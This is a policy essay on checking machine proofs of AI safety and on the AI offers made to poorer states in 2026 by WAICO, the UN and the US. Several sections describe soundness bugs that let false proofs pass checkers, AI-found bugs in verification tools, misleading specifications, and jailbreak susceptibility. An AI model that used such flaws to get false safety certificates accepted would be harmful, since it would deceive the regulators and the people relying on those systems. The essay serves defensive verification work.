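When ARIA cancelled its competition for AI development in 2025, it moved the £18 million set aside for the winning non-profit (about 30% of the programme's budget) to the toolkit. This probably helps poorer states, because the tools are open source or permissively licensed by default, while the non-profit would have worked under strict security rules. The applications that ARIA funds may still have proprietary or sensitive parts, so a state could receive the tools without the worked examples it would most like to copy.

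Ammann also discusses how to make a proof useful to people who had no part in producing it, such as a regulator judging a company's safety case. The regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question, while the company may want to keep parts of that system private. She thinks existing work on cryptography and supply-chain security is relevant but needs adapting to problems of this size.

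The programme ends in late 2027, and by May 2026 it had committed all its money for tools.

### How a shared service could work

No international body checks proofs about AI systems. The service described here would be built from parts that already exist, and its first case would be the small grid controller.

1. The supplier submits the specification (x stays between −1 and 1), the world model (next x = 0.5x + u, with u limited to 0.4 in size), the proof, the source code, and a *fingerprint* of the software. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code.
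2. The service confirms that the proof is about the submitted specification and adds no assumptions of its own. Otherwise a supplier could assume that x never leaves its limits and finish the proof in one line.
3. Several checkers by different teams examine the proof on an isolated machine, and all of them have to accept it.
4. The service builds the program from its source code and confirms that the fingerprint matches. The grid operator then calculates the fingerprint of the installed copy and compares the two.
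5. The service publishes the files, the results and the version of each checker, so that any ministry can repeat the work.
6. Anyone can challenge the result, for example by reporting a flaw in a checker, a device with the wrong fingerprint, or readings that contradict the world model.

The public website Comparator Live already does much of steps 2 and 3 for Lean proofs. Isolating submissions is sensible because they may contain hostile code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, warns that AI-written code could in theory delete all the files on the machine that compiles it.

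The service could settle the first two kinds of challenge by running a corrected checker or recalculating a fingerprint. A challenge to the world model takes judgement. Unexpected readings may come from a wrong coefficient or a faulty sensor, and somebody has to visit the site to find out which. In the meantime, the service could attach a warning to the certificate and notify every state that uses the same model. Like the test ban's data centre, it would report findings and leave members to decide how to respond.

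Members would also have to agree on which proof languages to accept. A service that accepted only Lean would exclude suppliers who work in Rocq or Isabelle, but accepting all three would mean maintaining three sets of checkers. Members would face this choice until the field converges on shared foundations, as Galois hopes it will.

### When the weights are secret

A proof is hardest to recheck when it depends on a neural network's weights and the supplier won't release them. To check a certificate for a network that controls a power grid, for example, the checker needs the weights to calculate what the network does. The supplier can publish a fingerprint of the weights, but a ministry cannot confirm that a model in a foreign data centre matches it.

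Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem through design, as with the small controller's limit on u. The supplier could publish the part that enforces the limit and keep the network secret. A proof treaty could encourage such designs by giving full recognition only to certificates that members can recheck.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows cryptographically that a secret file passes a test without revealing the file. A supplier could publish the fingerprint of its weights and then prove that the network with that fingerprint passes the certificate check. Researchers have built early versions of both parts. In 2024, a system called zkPi could show that someone held a valid Lean proof without revealing it, but only for a minority of the theorems in Lean's main library. Another system that year, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced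 a given output. A grid controller that acts several times a second could not supply such a proof for every action.

A much faster system could show that one secret model passed one test, but it still could not show that the data centre uses the same model for requests that come without a proof. The tools can also have soundness bugs. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that their AI auditor found one in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The bug allowed a dishonest user to forge a type of equation that many cryptographic schemes depend on. It affected only programs that used the library, and OpenVM's developers have fixed it.

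In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss other ways for outsiders to get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), these included protected computing hardware, repeating a developer's computations, and physical sensors.

### False proofs that passed

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a soundness bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the official checker failed to examine one part of a certain kind of definition. This let it accept a contradiction, from which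 one can prove anything, including that an unsafe controller is safe.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, because of an unrelated bug. Someone looking for a loophole can combine a flaw in one checker with a flaw in another, so the two together could accept more false proofs than the one in a million expected if each accepted one in 1,000 at random. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its authors had copied that part of the design. The number of checkers in a shared service would therefore matter less than how differently they were built.

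Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a bug report on 28 July. OpenAI then lent them an AI specialised in cybersecurity, which found more mistakes in the official checker. Nanoda, another checker, caught all of those, which is a good reason to run both.

Other tools have similar problems. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes using a frontier AI model to attack five popular verification tools. The model found confirmed soundness bugs in z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2. The post presents this as an anecdote and gives no details of the bugs, so it is hard to tell how easily a dishonest supplier could have used them.

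A flaw can also lie outside the checker itself. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a nonsensical proof next to Lean's blue marks of approval. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a text, which went wrong when given an extremely large position. A service should therefore run its checkers separately from the much larger program in which people write proofs.

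#### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean's developers now make this separation easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a finished proof and rechecks it in isolation, optionally with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory the proof relies on is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close human supervision.

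This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not in the compiler that turns it into machine code. The developers therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions. The official checker checked con-leche's own proof, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in that older program.

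*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends paying bounties to people who report soundness bugs and listing the bugs in the public catalogue of security flaws. The bounties would have to be generous, because a bug might be worth more than a few thousand dollars to a supplier that could use it to get a false certificate and sell an unsafe product in every member state.

After each fix, the service would have to recheck its old certificates, but this need not take long. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 certificates of 100,000 lines each would take a little over an hour.

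### Proofs too large to check at home

Some proofs are far larger. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can colour the whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility takes up 200 terabytes, which would take about six months to download at 100 megabits per second.

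The researchers also produced a 68-gigabyte version from which anyone could reconstruct the proof. It would download in an hour and a half, but reconstructing and checking the proof takes about 30,000 hours of processor time, or five months on an eight-core computer.

AI has made large proofs more common. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If con-leche ran as fast as it does on Mathlib, the check itself would take about nine minutes, but de Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to projects of this size. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and some mathematicians are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

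A poorer state could use the shared service's computers for such proofs, but it would then have to trust the service. Checking a random sample of steps at home would not help much, because a single false step invalidates a proof and a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of including that step. It would be safer to have several regional centres run the complete check separately. Suppliers can also work harder to find short proofs. The proof for the small controller takes one line of arithmetic, and a treaty could set a size limit for systems of that kind.

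### A valid proof of the wrong statement

None of these precautions helps if the specification is wrong. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equality with a subtraction that had to give zero. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. Of the 999,998 numbers he tested, this answer was correct only for 6. All six checks on Comparator Live correctly accepted the proof because the submitted statement was true.

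A grid specification could go wrong in the same way. If it required demand minus supply to equal zero, and the proof tool's subtraction returned zero instead of a negative number, a demand of 100 and a supply of 150 would satisfy it. A system proved to meet the specification could then still produce a dangerous surplus.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work even for an expert. Xena discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. In his view, the success of the proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false. A successful proof doesn't give the same reassurance about a safety specification,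 because a limit that is too loose makes the proof easier.

Translating ordinary language into a formal specification adds a further difficulty. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than problems no computer program can solve, such as predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Treaties are more ambiguous than mathematics, and diplomats sometimes leave a phrase vague so that everyone can sign, but a formal specification has to choose one meaning. A state that cannot read the specification might agree to a sentence in the treaty and then be bound by somebody else's interpretation of it.

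People with no training in logic can help check a specification by testing it on specific cases. In Karazoupis's experiment, trying the statement on the number 20 exposed the problem. Grid engineers who have never seen Lean could similarly list situations they know to be dangerous and ask whether the specification allows them. A shared service could require suppliers to answer these questions publicly. This would catch many errors, but it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

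Some replies to *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* are more optimistic about specification. One commenter argues that it is easy if engineers choose the right boundary. For a program that confines untrusted software, it may be enough to require that nothing inside can write to a file outside. Adam Chlipala, a researcher the post names as a possible leader for such work, expects AI to redesign entire systems around simpler goals. It might replace a whole nuclear power station, for example, so that nobody has to reconstruct the requirements of one old component. A country that cannot afford a new power station would still have to write specifications for the one it has.

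### Training on several continents

The same post argues for training specialists worldwide. Banks, hospitals and utilities in Morocco, India and Mexico will face the same AI-assisted attacks as those in the United States, and outsiders often don't know what the local software is supposed to do. The post proposes an international fellowship with sites in cities such as Cambridge, Cape Town, Hong Kong and Berkeley, whose graduates would take their skills home. It also suggests a two- to three-month online course for working engineers, and teams of specialists to help companies and cities secure particular systems.

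Chlipala replied that university research groups are better at this. He would bet that individual American groups currently produce more well-trained people than all AI safety fellowships combined, though he accepts that more investment could change the ratio. The post's author strongly agreed about the value of long-standing institutions. Neither gave figures, and both have a stake in the answer, since Chlipala invited funders to contact him and the post's author co-created a fellowship.

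They may also be describing different jobs. Developing new verification tools takes the years of practice that a doctorate provides. Auditing a supplier's specification mostly takes knowledge of the local system and the ability to recognise a worthless proof, which the proposed online course would teach. A treaty could pay for short courses first, but people who finish them need somewhere to work. Permanent posts at universities in the recipient countries would give them a reason to stay and let those countries train the next group themselves.

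### How dangerous are the tools?

A proof checker only accepts or rejects proofs, so unlike an enrichment plant, it has no dangerous second use. Suppliers therefore have no good security reason to withhold checkers or courses in using them.

AI systems that can write proofs are different, because much of the skill they need is also useful for attacking software. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs. To prove that a program never crashes, a model has to account for every way it might crash, and a failed proof often reveals an attack. A treaty that gave every member an unrestricted proof-writing model would therefore also give them a capable hacking tool.

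Suppliers could host the model and monitor its use, or find the proofs themselves and send only the results. Either option would reduce the danger but make the recipient dependent on them again. Restricting access also becomes harder to justify as downloadable models improve. ARIA redirected its planned applications partly because it no longer expected high-risk AI to stay closed.

Open tools may also speed up AI development in general. Dalrymple told ARIA that frontier companies could use the toolkit to train their next models, because a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests. He sees this as a benefit, since the new models would be better at using the tools. But the companies with the most computing power would gain first, and a treaty meant to slow them down might have to account for that.

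Publishing everything poses a more immediate risk to the states that use the service. A detailed world model of a national grid would show an attacker which assumptions to break. A state could publish the general specification and show the sensitive measurements only to a few inspectors it chose, but other members could not then recheck the part of the proof that relies on those measurements.

### Who would pay for upkeep

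An open licence lets a state keep using a tool after its makers lose interest, but an old checker soon becomes unsafe, as the week-old copy of nanoda showed. Somebody has to fix the checker's bugs, tell every ministry about the new version and keep the documentation current. Ammann lists maintenance, standards and governance of the toolkit after 2027 among the questions ARIA has yet to answer.

The service need not be expensive. Suppose it employed 15 engineers at $200,000 each a year and spent another $1 million a year on computers and bounties. The total, $4 million, would be about 3% of the test ban organisation's annual budget. If members split it according to the United Nations scale of assessments, the largest contributor would pay $880,000 a year and the smallest contributors $40 each. This would cover only the common tools, and each state would still have to pay for its own specifications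 and measurements.

AI companies could also contribute, since they would use the tools for training and sell products with the certificates. They should not be the only funders, because the service would judge their proofs. Aarne and Petrie point out that open-source security projects usually have limited resources, and that governments and philanthropists could easily change this. They also recommend that rival states review a shared design together and require a justification for each choice, so that nobody can hide a weakness in it. A treaty budget could employ maintainers in several countries, so that the tools would survive if any one company or government changed its plans.

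## What states without AI capacity are being offered in 2026

A state needs AI systems before it needs a proof checker for them, so most of what governments offered poorer states in 2026 was more basic than open proof tools: training, computing power, loans and access to models. A state could join a new organisation led by China, take part in several United Nations bodies, buy American systems with help from American public lenders, or download a Chinese model without signing a treaty.

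### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

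The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos each sent a senior minister to sign. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The members range from China, which has some of the world's best AI companies, to Dominica, an island state of about 70,000 people.

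Many governments have not joined. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, which opened the day after the signing.

Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, describes the planned work of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The priority is capacity building through staff training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. WAICO will also match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and encourage members to develop open-source software together. It will support the UN on governance and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that UN members adopted in 2024. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation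 Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards and make members' systems work together.

Xinhua reports that the agreement covers the organisation's structure, decision procedure and membership rules, but gives no details of them. The official announcements also omit the budget, how members will divide it, and any specific duties. These details will determine how much say a poor member has. If each of the 38 members that China counted in November has one vote and a simple majority decides, any 20 of them could adopt a work programme that China disliked. Under a consensus rule, any member, including Dominica or China, could block a decision. If votes followed contributions, China would probably control most decisions, because it is likely to be the largest donor.

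Any duties in the agreement are probably light. According to Xinhua, members remain free to cooperate with anyone else, and joining will not place "unnecessary" limits on their AI development. That wording allows some limits, but none of the announcements mentions inspections or a ban on any kind of system. By contrast, states that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons gave up an important option before they received any help. A state risks little by joining WAICO, but it also has little to withhold if the help never comes.

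The organisation was still taking shape at the end of the year. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify it and would work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical help for developing countries (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

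### Partner, sales channel or both

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that China had launched in 2023, and said a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading international institution. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports both speeches. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's comparison of WAICO's openness with American export controls and closed groups of allies. All of this praise was for the organisation's purpose, since it had not yet delivered anything.

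*China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) is a collection of short comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia. The critics among its contributors are more concerned with what China gets. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues that organisations shape accepted practice by training officials and setting standards, even if few people read their declarations. He expects WAICO to make state control of information look normal. But he thinks China's ambition to lead AI governance has so far exceeded its influence.

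His point about training is particularly relevant to verification. An official who learns to write specifications on a course in Shanghai or Washington will probably also learn which harms the teachers think worth specifying. Although a course on proof tools can be fairly neutral, since the rules of logic are the same everywhere, a course on deciding what a content filter or a police system must never do cannot. A state would do well to send its people to more than one such course.

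Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, is less alarmed. She sees WAICO mostly as a way to bring together what China already does with individual countries. Xi Jinping has promised AI training for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions and an AI weather warning system. Blablová thinks China will gain partners, support for its positions at the UN, and customers for its AI. She also expects Chinese standards to spread through the models and equipment. She notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to *jailbreak*, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. If WAICO led to stricter testing, people outside its member countries would benefit too.

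A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, described a stronger organisation with the same name. It would have had authority to harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology, which would have made it a real bargain of access for restraint. The version that governments signed covers standards and technology transfer, but apparently not monitoring.

### The United Nations: a seat for everyone, little money

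Every UN member can take part in the UN's work on AI, whichever supplier it prefers. In 2024, an advisory body to the secretary-general reported in *Governing AI for Humanity* that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. The body recommended measures including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a network of training centres and a fund.

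*Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), the Russian text of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, sets the terms for the panel and the dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and deal only with non-military AI. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

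The panel's July 2026 report covered states that cannot build, inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on, and a brief on capacity building followed in November. A state doesn't need to fix all three weaknesses at once. The researchers in the Czech Republic who found weak keys in German security chips, for example, had no factory to make such chips. A small country would probably spend its money better by paying a few people to inspect and audit AI systems than by trying to train a large model, which would be out of date within months.

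The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next will be in New York in 2027. Its agenda includes capacity gaps, safe and trustworthy AI, and open-source models. It cannot bind governments or oblige a supplier to deliver anything, but a state without an AI industry can use it to complain about access in front of both powers.

Developing countries have received plenty of support on paper. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States backed it. The resolution called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that China uses when it objects to export controls. Training institutions are also beginning to organise. Members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network held a roundtable at the Shanghai conference,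 according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026).

The fund would be the most expensive part for governments. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. Contributions would be voluntary, like those that pay for most of the nuclear agency's technical aid. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main grouping of developing countries, $3 billion comes to about $22 million each. The hypothetical state with 20 AI systems would need slightly more than that, $23.2 million, to keep them certified for ten years. If the fund also had to finance a proof requirement of that size, it would have almost nothing left for computers or general training, even if it met its target.

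### American systems on credit

The American offer is commercial, with public financing. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an export programme for "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care and farming. Groups of companies propose the packages and name the countries they want to sell to. The department chooses among the proposals after consulting other agencies, and the selected groups can get federal loans, guarantees and political-risk insurance.

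Cheaper credit can make a real difference. A government that borrowed $100 million for a small data centre and repaid it in equal annual amounts over five years, roughly the useful life of the chips, would pay $27.7 million a year at 12% interest and $23.7 million at 6%. The $4 million saved each year would cover the upkeep of many certificates. But the buyer cannot apply to the programme directly, so a country too small or too poor to interest a group of American companies will not appear in any proposal.

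In February 2026 the White House announced Tech Corps, a smaller programme for the people who would have to run such systems. Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills would help partner countries use American AI. They could be valuable in a hospital or a farm ministry, but their purpose is to help people use American products. A ministry that wants to question a supplier's specification needs staff who stay after the volunteers leave.

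Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a coalition to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India in February. Its declaration is not binding and does not promise members any set quantity or price of chips. Most members have something the supply chain needs, such as factories, capital or large numbers of engineers. A poor state with useful minerals might be able to join, but one with neither minerals nor money has little to offer.

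In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting rules. These rules are meant mainly to keep the technology from being diverted, above all to China. They don't require evidence that an AI system running on the chips is safe for the people who use it.

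American terms also change quickly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import, while largely exempting 18 close partners. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, two days before companies had to comply. Most of the countries affected were better off without the cap, but they had no part in setting or removing it.

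### Nineteen days without two models

The clearest case of revocable access in AI so far came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order issued that month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, concludes that a licensing system exists in practice.

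A nineteen-day interruption is harder on a tax office or hospital that has built its procedures around one model than on someone who drafts letters with a chatbot and can switch to an older model or a competitor's. The customers had not broken any agreement and could do nothing to end the interruption. When the United States changed the terms for India's Tarapur reactors, the dispute at least lasted years, which left time to find another supplier.

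Under a proof requirement, a sudden withdrawal could do more or less damage, depending on the system's design. If the proof doesn't depend on the neural network inside the device, as with the small grid controller, the operator could replace the network overnight and keep the certificate. An operator whose proof depended on the withdrawn model's weights would need a new proof before switching on the replacement. States that expect interruptions therefore have another reason to prefer systems with a separate, simple safeguard.

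The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 could affect a different kind of access. They would apply to 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse. Exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

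For a state worried about dependence, the draft protects the wrong part of the offer. It requires licences for restricted models that the state could install and keep, but not for services that a Chinese company can switch off. The exemption for published models is still valuable, because a ministry that has downloaded one can keep using it. But officials in Beijing could use even simplified licensing to delay the next release.

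The best downloadable model in December 2026 was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Raschka's measure, it was about three months behind the leading closed models, while the best American downloadable model was about six months behind. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who also wrote for CEIAS, points to a commercial risk as well. Since anyone can run an open model, its developer cannot charge much for it, and Chinese AI companies may lack the money to keep up. A state that plans around free Chinese models therefore depends on both the export rules and the developers' finances.

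Blablová wrote in August that China might look like the more predictable of the two powers because American policy was changing so rapidly. The October draft weakens that argument somewhat, but it is only a proposal with broad exemptions, and the American controls had already cut users off from two models.

### The offers side by side

| Offer | What a state gets | Main condition | Who decides | What it could lose |
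|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Training, joint research, contact with suppliers | Membership, with few known duties | Members, under voting rules missing from the announcements | Future projects |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific advice and a seat in the discussion | UN membership | All UN members, with an independent panel | Little, since the reports are public |
| Proposed UN fund | Money for skills, data and computing | Not settled | Not settled | New money, if donors stop paying |
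| American export programme | Equipment, models and applications, possibly on cheaper credit | Payment and American export rules | Companies and the Commerce Department | Hosted models, updates and spare parts |
| Pax Silica | A part in planning and investment for the supply chain | A useful contribution to the supply chain | Mainly the United States | Its place, since nothing is binding |
| Downloadable Chinese models | A model to run and adapt | The developer's licence | The developer and, increasingly, Beijing | Future versions |

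None of these offers appears to include training in formal verification, and none requires a machine-checked proof in return. WAICO comes closest in principle, because its role in harmonising technical standards could one day extend to specifications and methods of checking them. The American packages must include security measures, but protecting a system against hackers doesn't ensure that it gives a nurse the correct dose. The UN panel has drawn attention to auditing but lacks the money to pay auditors.

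A recipient could still ask for evidence. Suppose the weather warning system that Xi promised catches 95% of dangerous storms in a country with many radar stations, but only 80% in a country with few. The supplier could truthfully quote the 95% figure to both governments. To learn the 80% figure, the second country would need its own storm records and someone who can compare them with the system's warnings. That person wouldn't need to know formal logic, and a state needs the same skill to notice that a foreign world model doesn't fit its own grid.

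The Shanghai seminars and the Tech Corps could each include a few weeks of training in writing requirements and testing a supplier's claims against local data, at very little cost to the suppliers. Suppliers may be reluctant to fund this, because trained customers ask harder questions and sometimes turn down offers.

### Bargaining with two suppliers

A state is in a stronger position when two rival suppliers want its business than when only one does. Suppose a country will choose either American or Chinese systems for its public services, and being chosen is worth 8 arbitrary units to the United States and 6 to China. If only the United States made an offer, it could win by offering almost nothing, because the country would otherwise go without. If China also bids, the United States has to offer slightly more than 6, so the country gains about 6 from the rivalry even if it has no technology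 of its own.

Competition also makes it harder for one supplier to insist on safety. Suppose the United States required proofs that cost the country 4 to provide. To match a Chinese offer of 6 without that condition, it would have to offer 10, more than the contract is worth to it, so it would either lose the contract or drop the requirement. If both suppliers required proofs, China could still offer no more than 6, leaving the country with 2 after the cost of the proofs. The United States could then win by offering slightly more than 6, so the requirement would survive and the country would bear its whole cost.

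| Who requires proofs | Likely winner | Country's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | United States | About 6 |
| United States only | China, or the United States if it drops the condition | About 4 to 6 |
| Both | United States | About 2 |
| Both, and a fund pays for the proofs | United States | About 6 |

The gain in the second row could be as low as 4, because China would only have to beat the best American offer, which is worth 8 minus 4 for the burden of providing proofs. The example leaves out the value of safer systems, which would also make the requirement more attractive to the country. It still explains why full-scope safeguards had little influence until nuclear exporters adopted them together. A common proof requirement would need to be paired with something like the Multilateral Fund, or poorer states would see two rivals joining forces to demand more in exchange for access.

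A state does not always have to choose just one offer. Members of WAICO may work with anyone, so a government could send its engineers to Shanghai, buy American chips and keep a downloaded model in reserve. That would protect it better against a quarrel with one supplier than any promise would. But suppliers may not accept every combination. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, and other buyers of the most advanced American chips may face similar demands.

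Suppliers also compete harder for some states than for others. Indonesia has a huge market and the Gulf states have capital. Dominica has neither, but its vote in the UN General Assembly counts as much as theirs, which may be why China wanted its signature. Small states could get more by negotiating together, an idea also found in the proposal for a shared approver of chip rules. The 37 members of WAICO other than China could already try this through the organisation, though Russia's interests are very different from Togo's.

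These states could realistically ask for advance notice of withdrawal first. If a hospital system takes 60 days to move to another model, a contract that guarantees 90 days' notice gives it time to switch before it loses access, though the switch would still cost money. Both governments would want an exception for urgent dangers, and the June controls suggest how readily they might use it. A copy of an older model kept on the country's own machines would cover those cases, provided someone there has already tested that the hospital can run on it.
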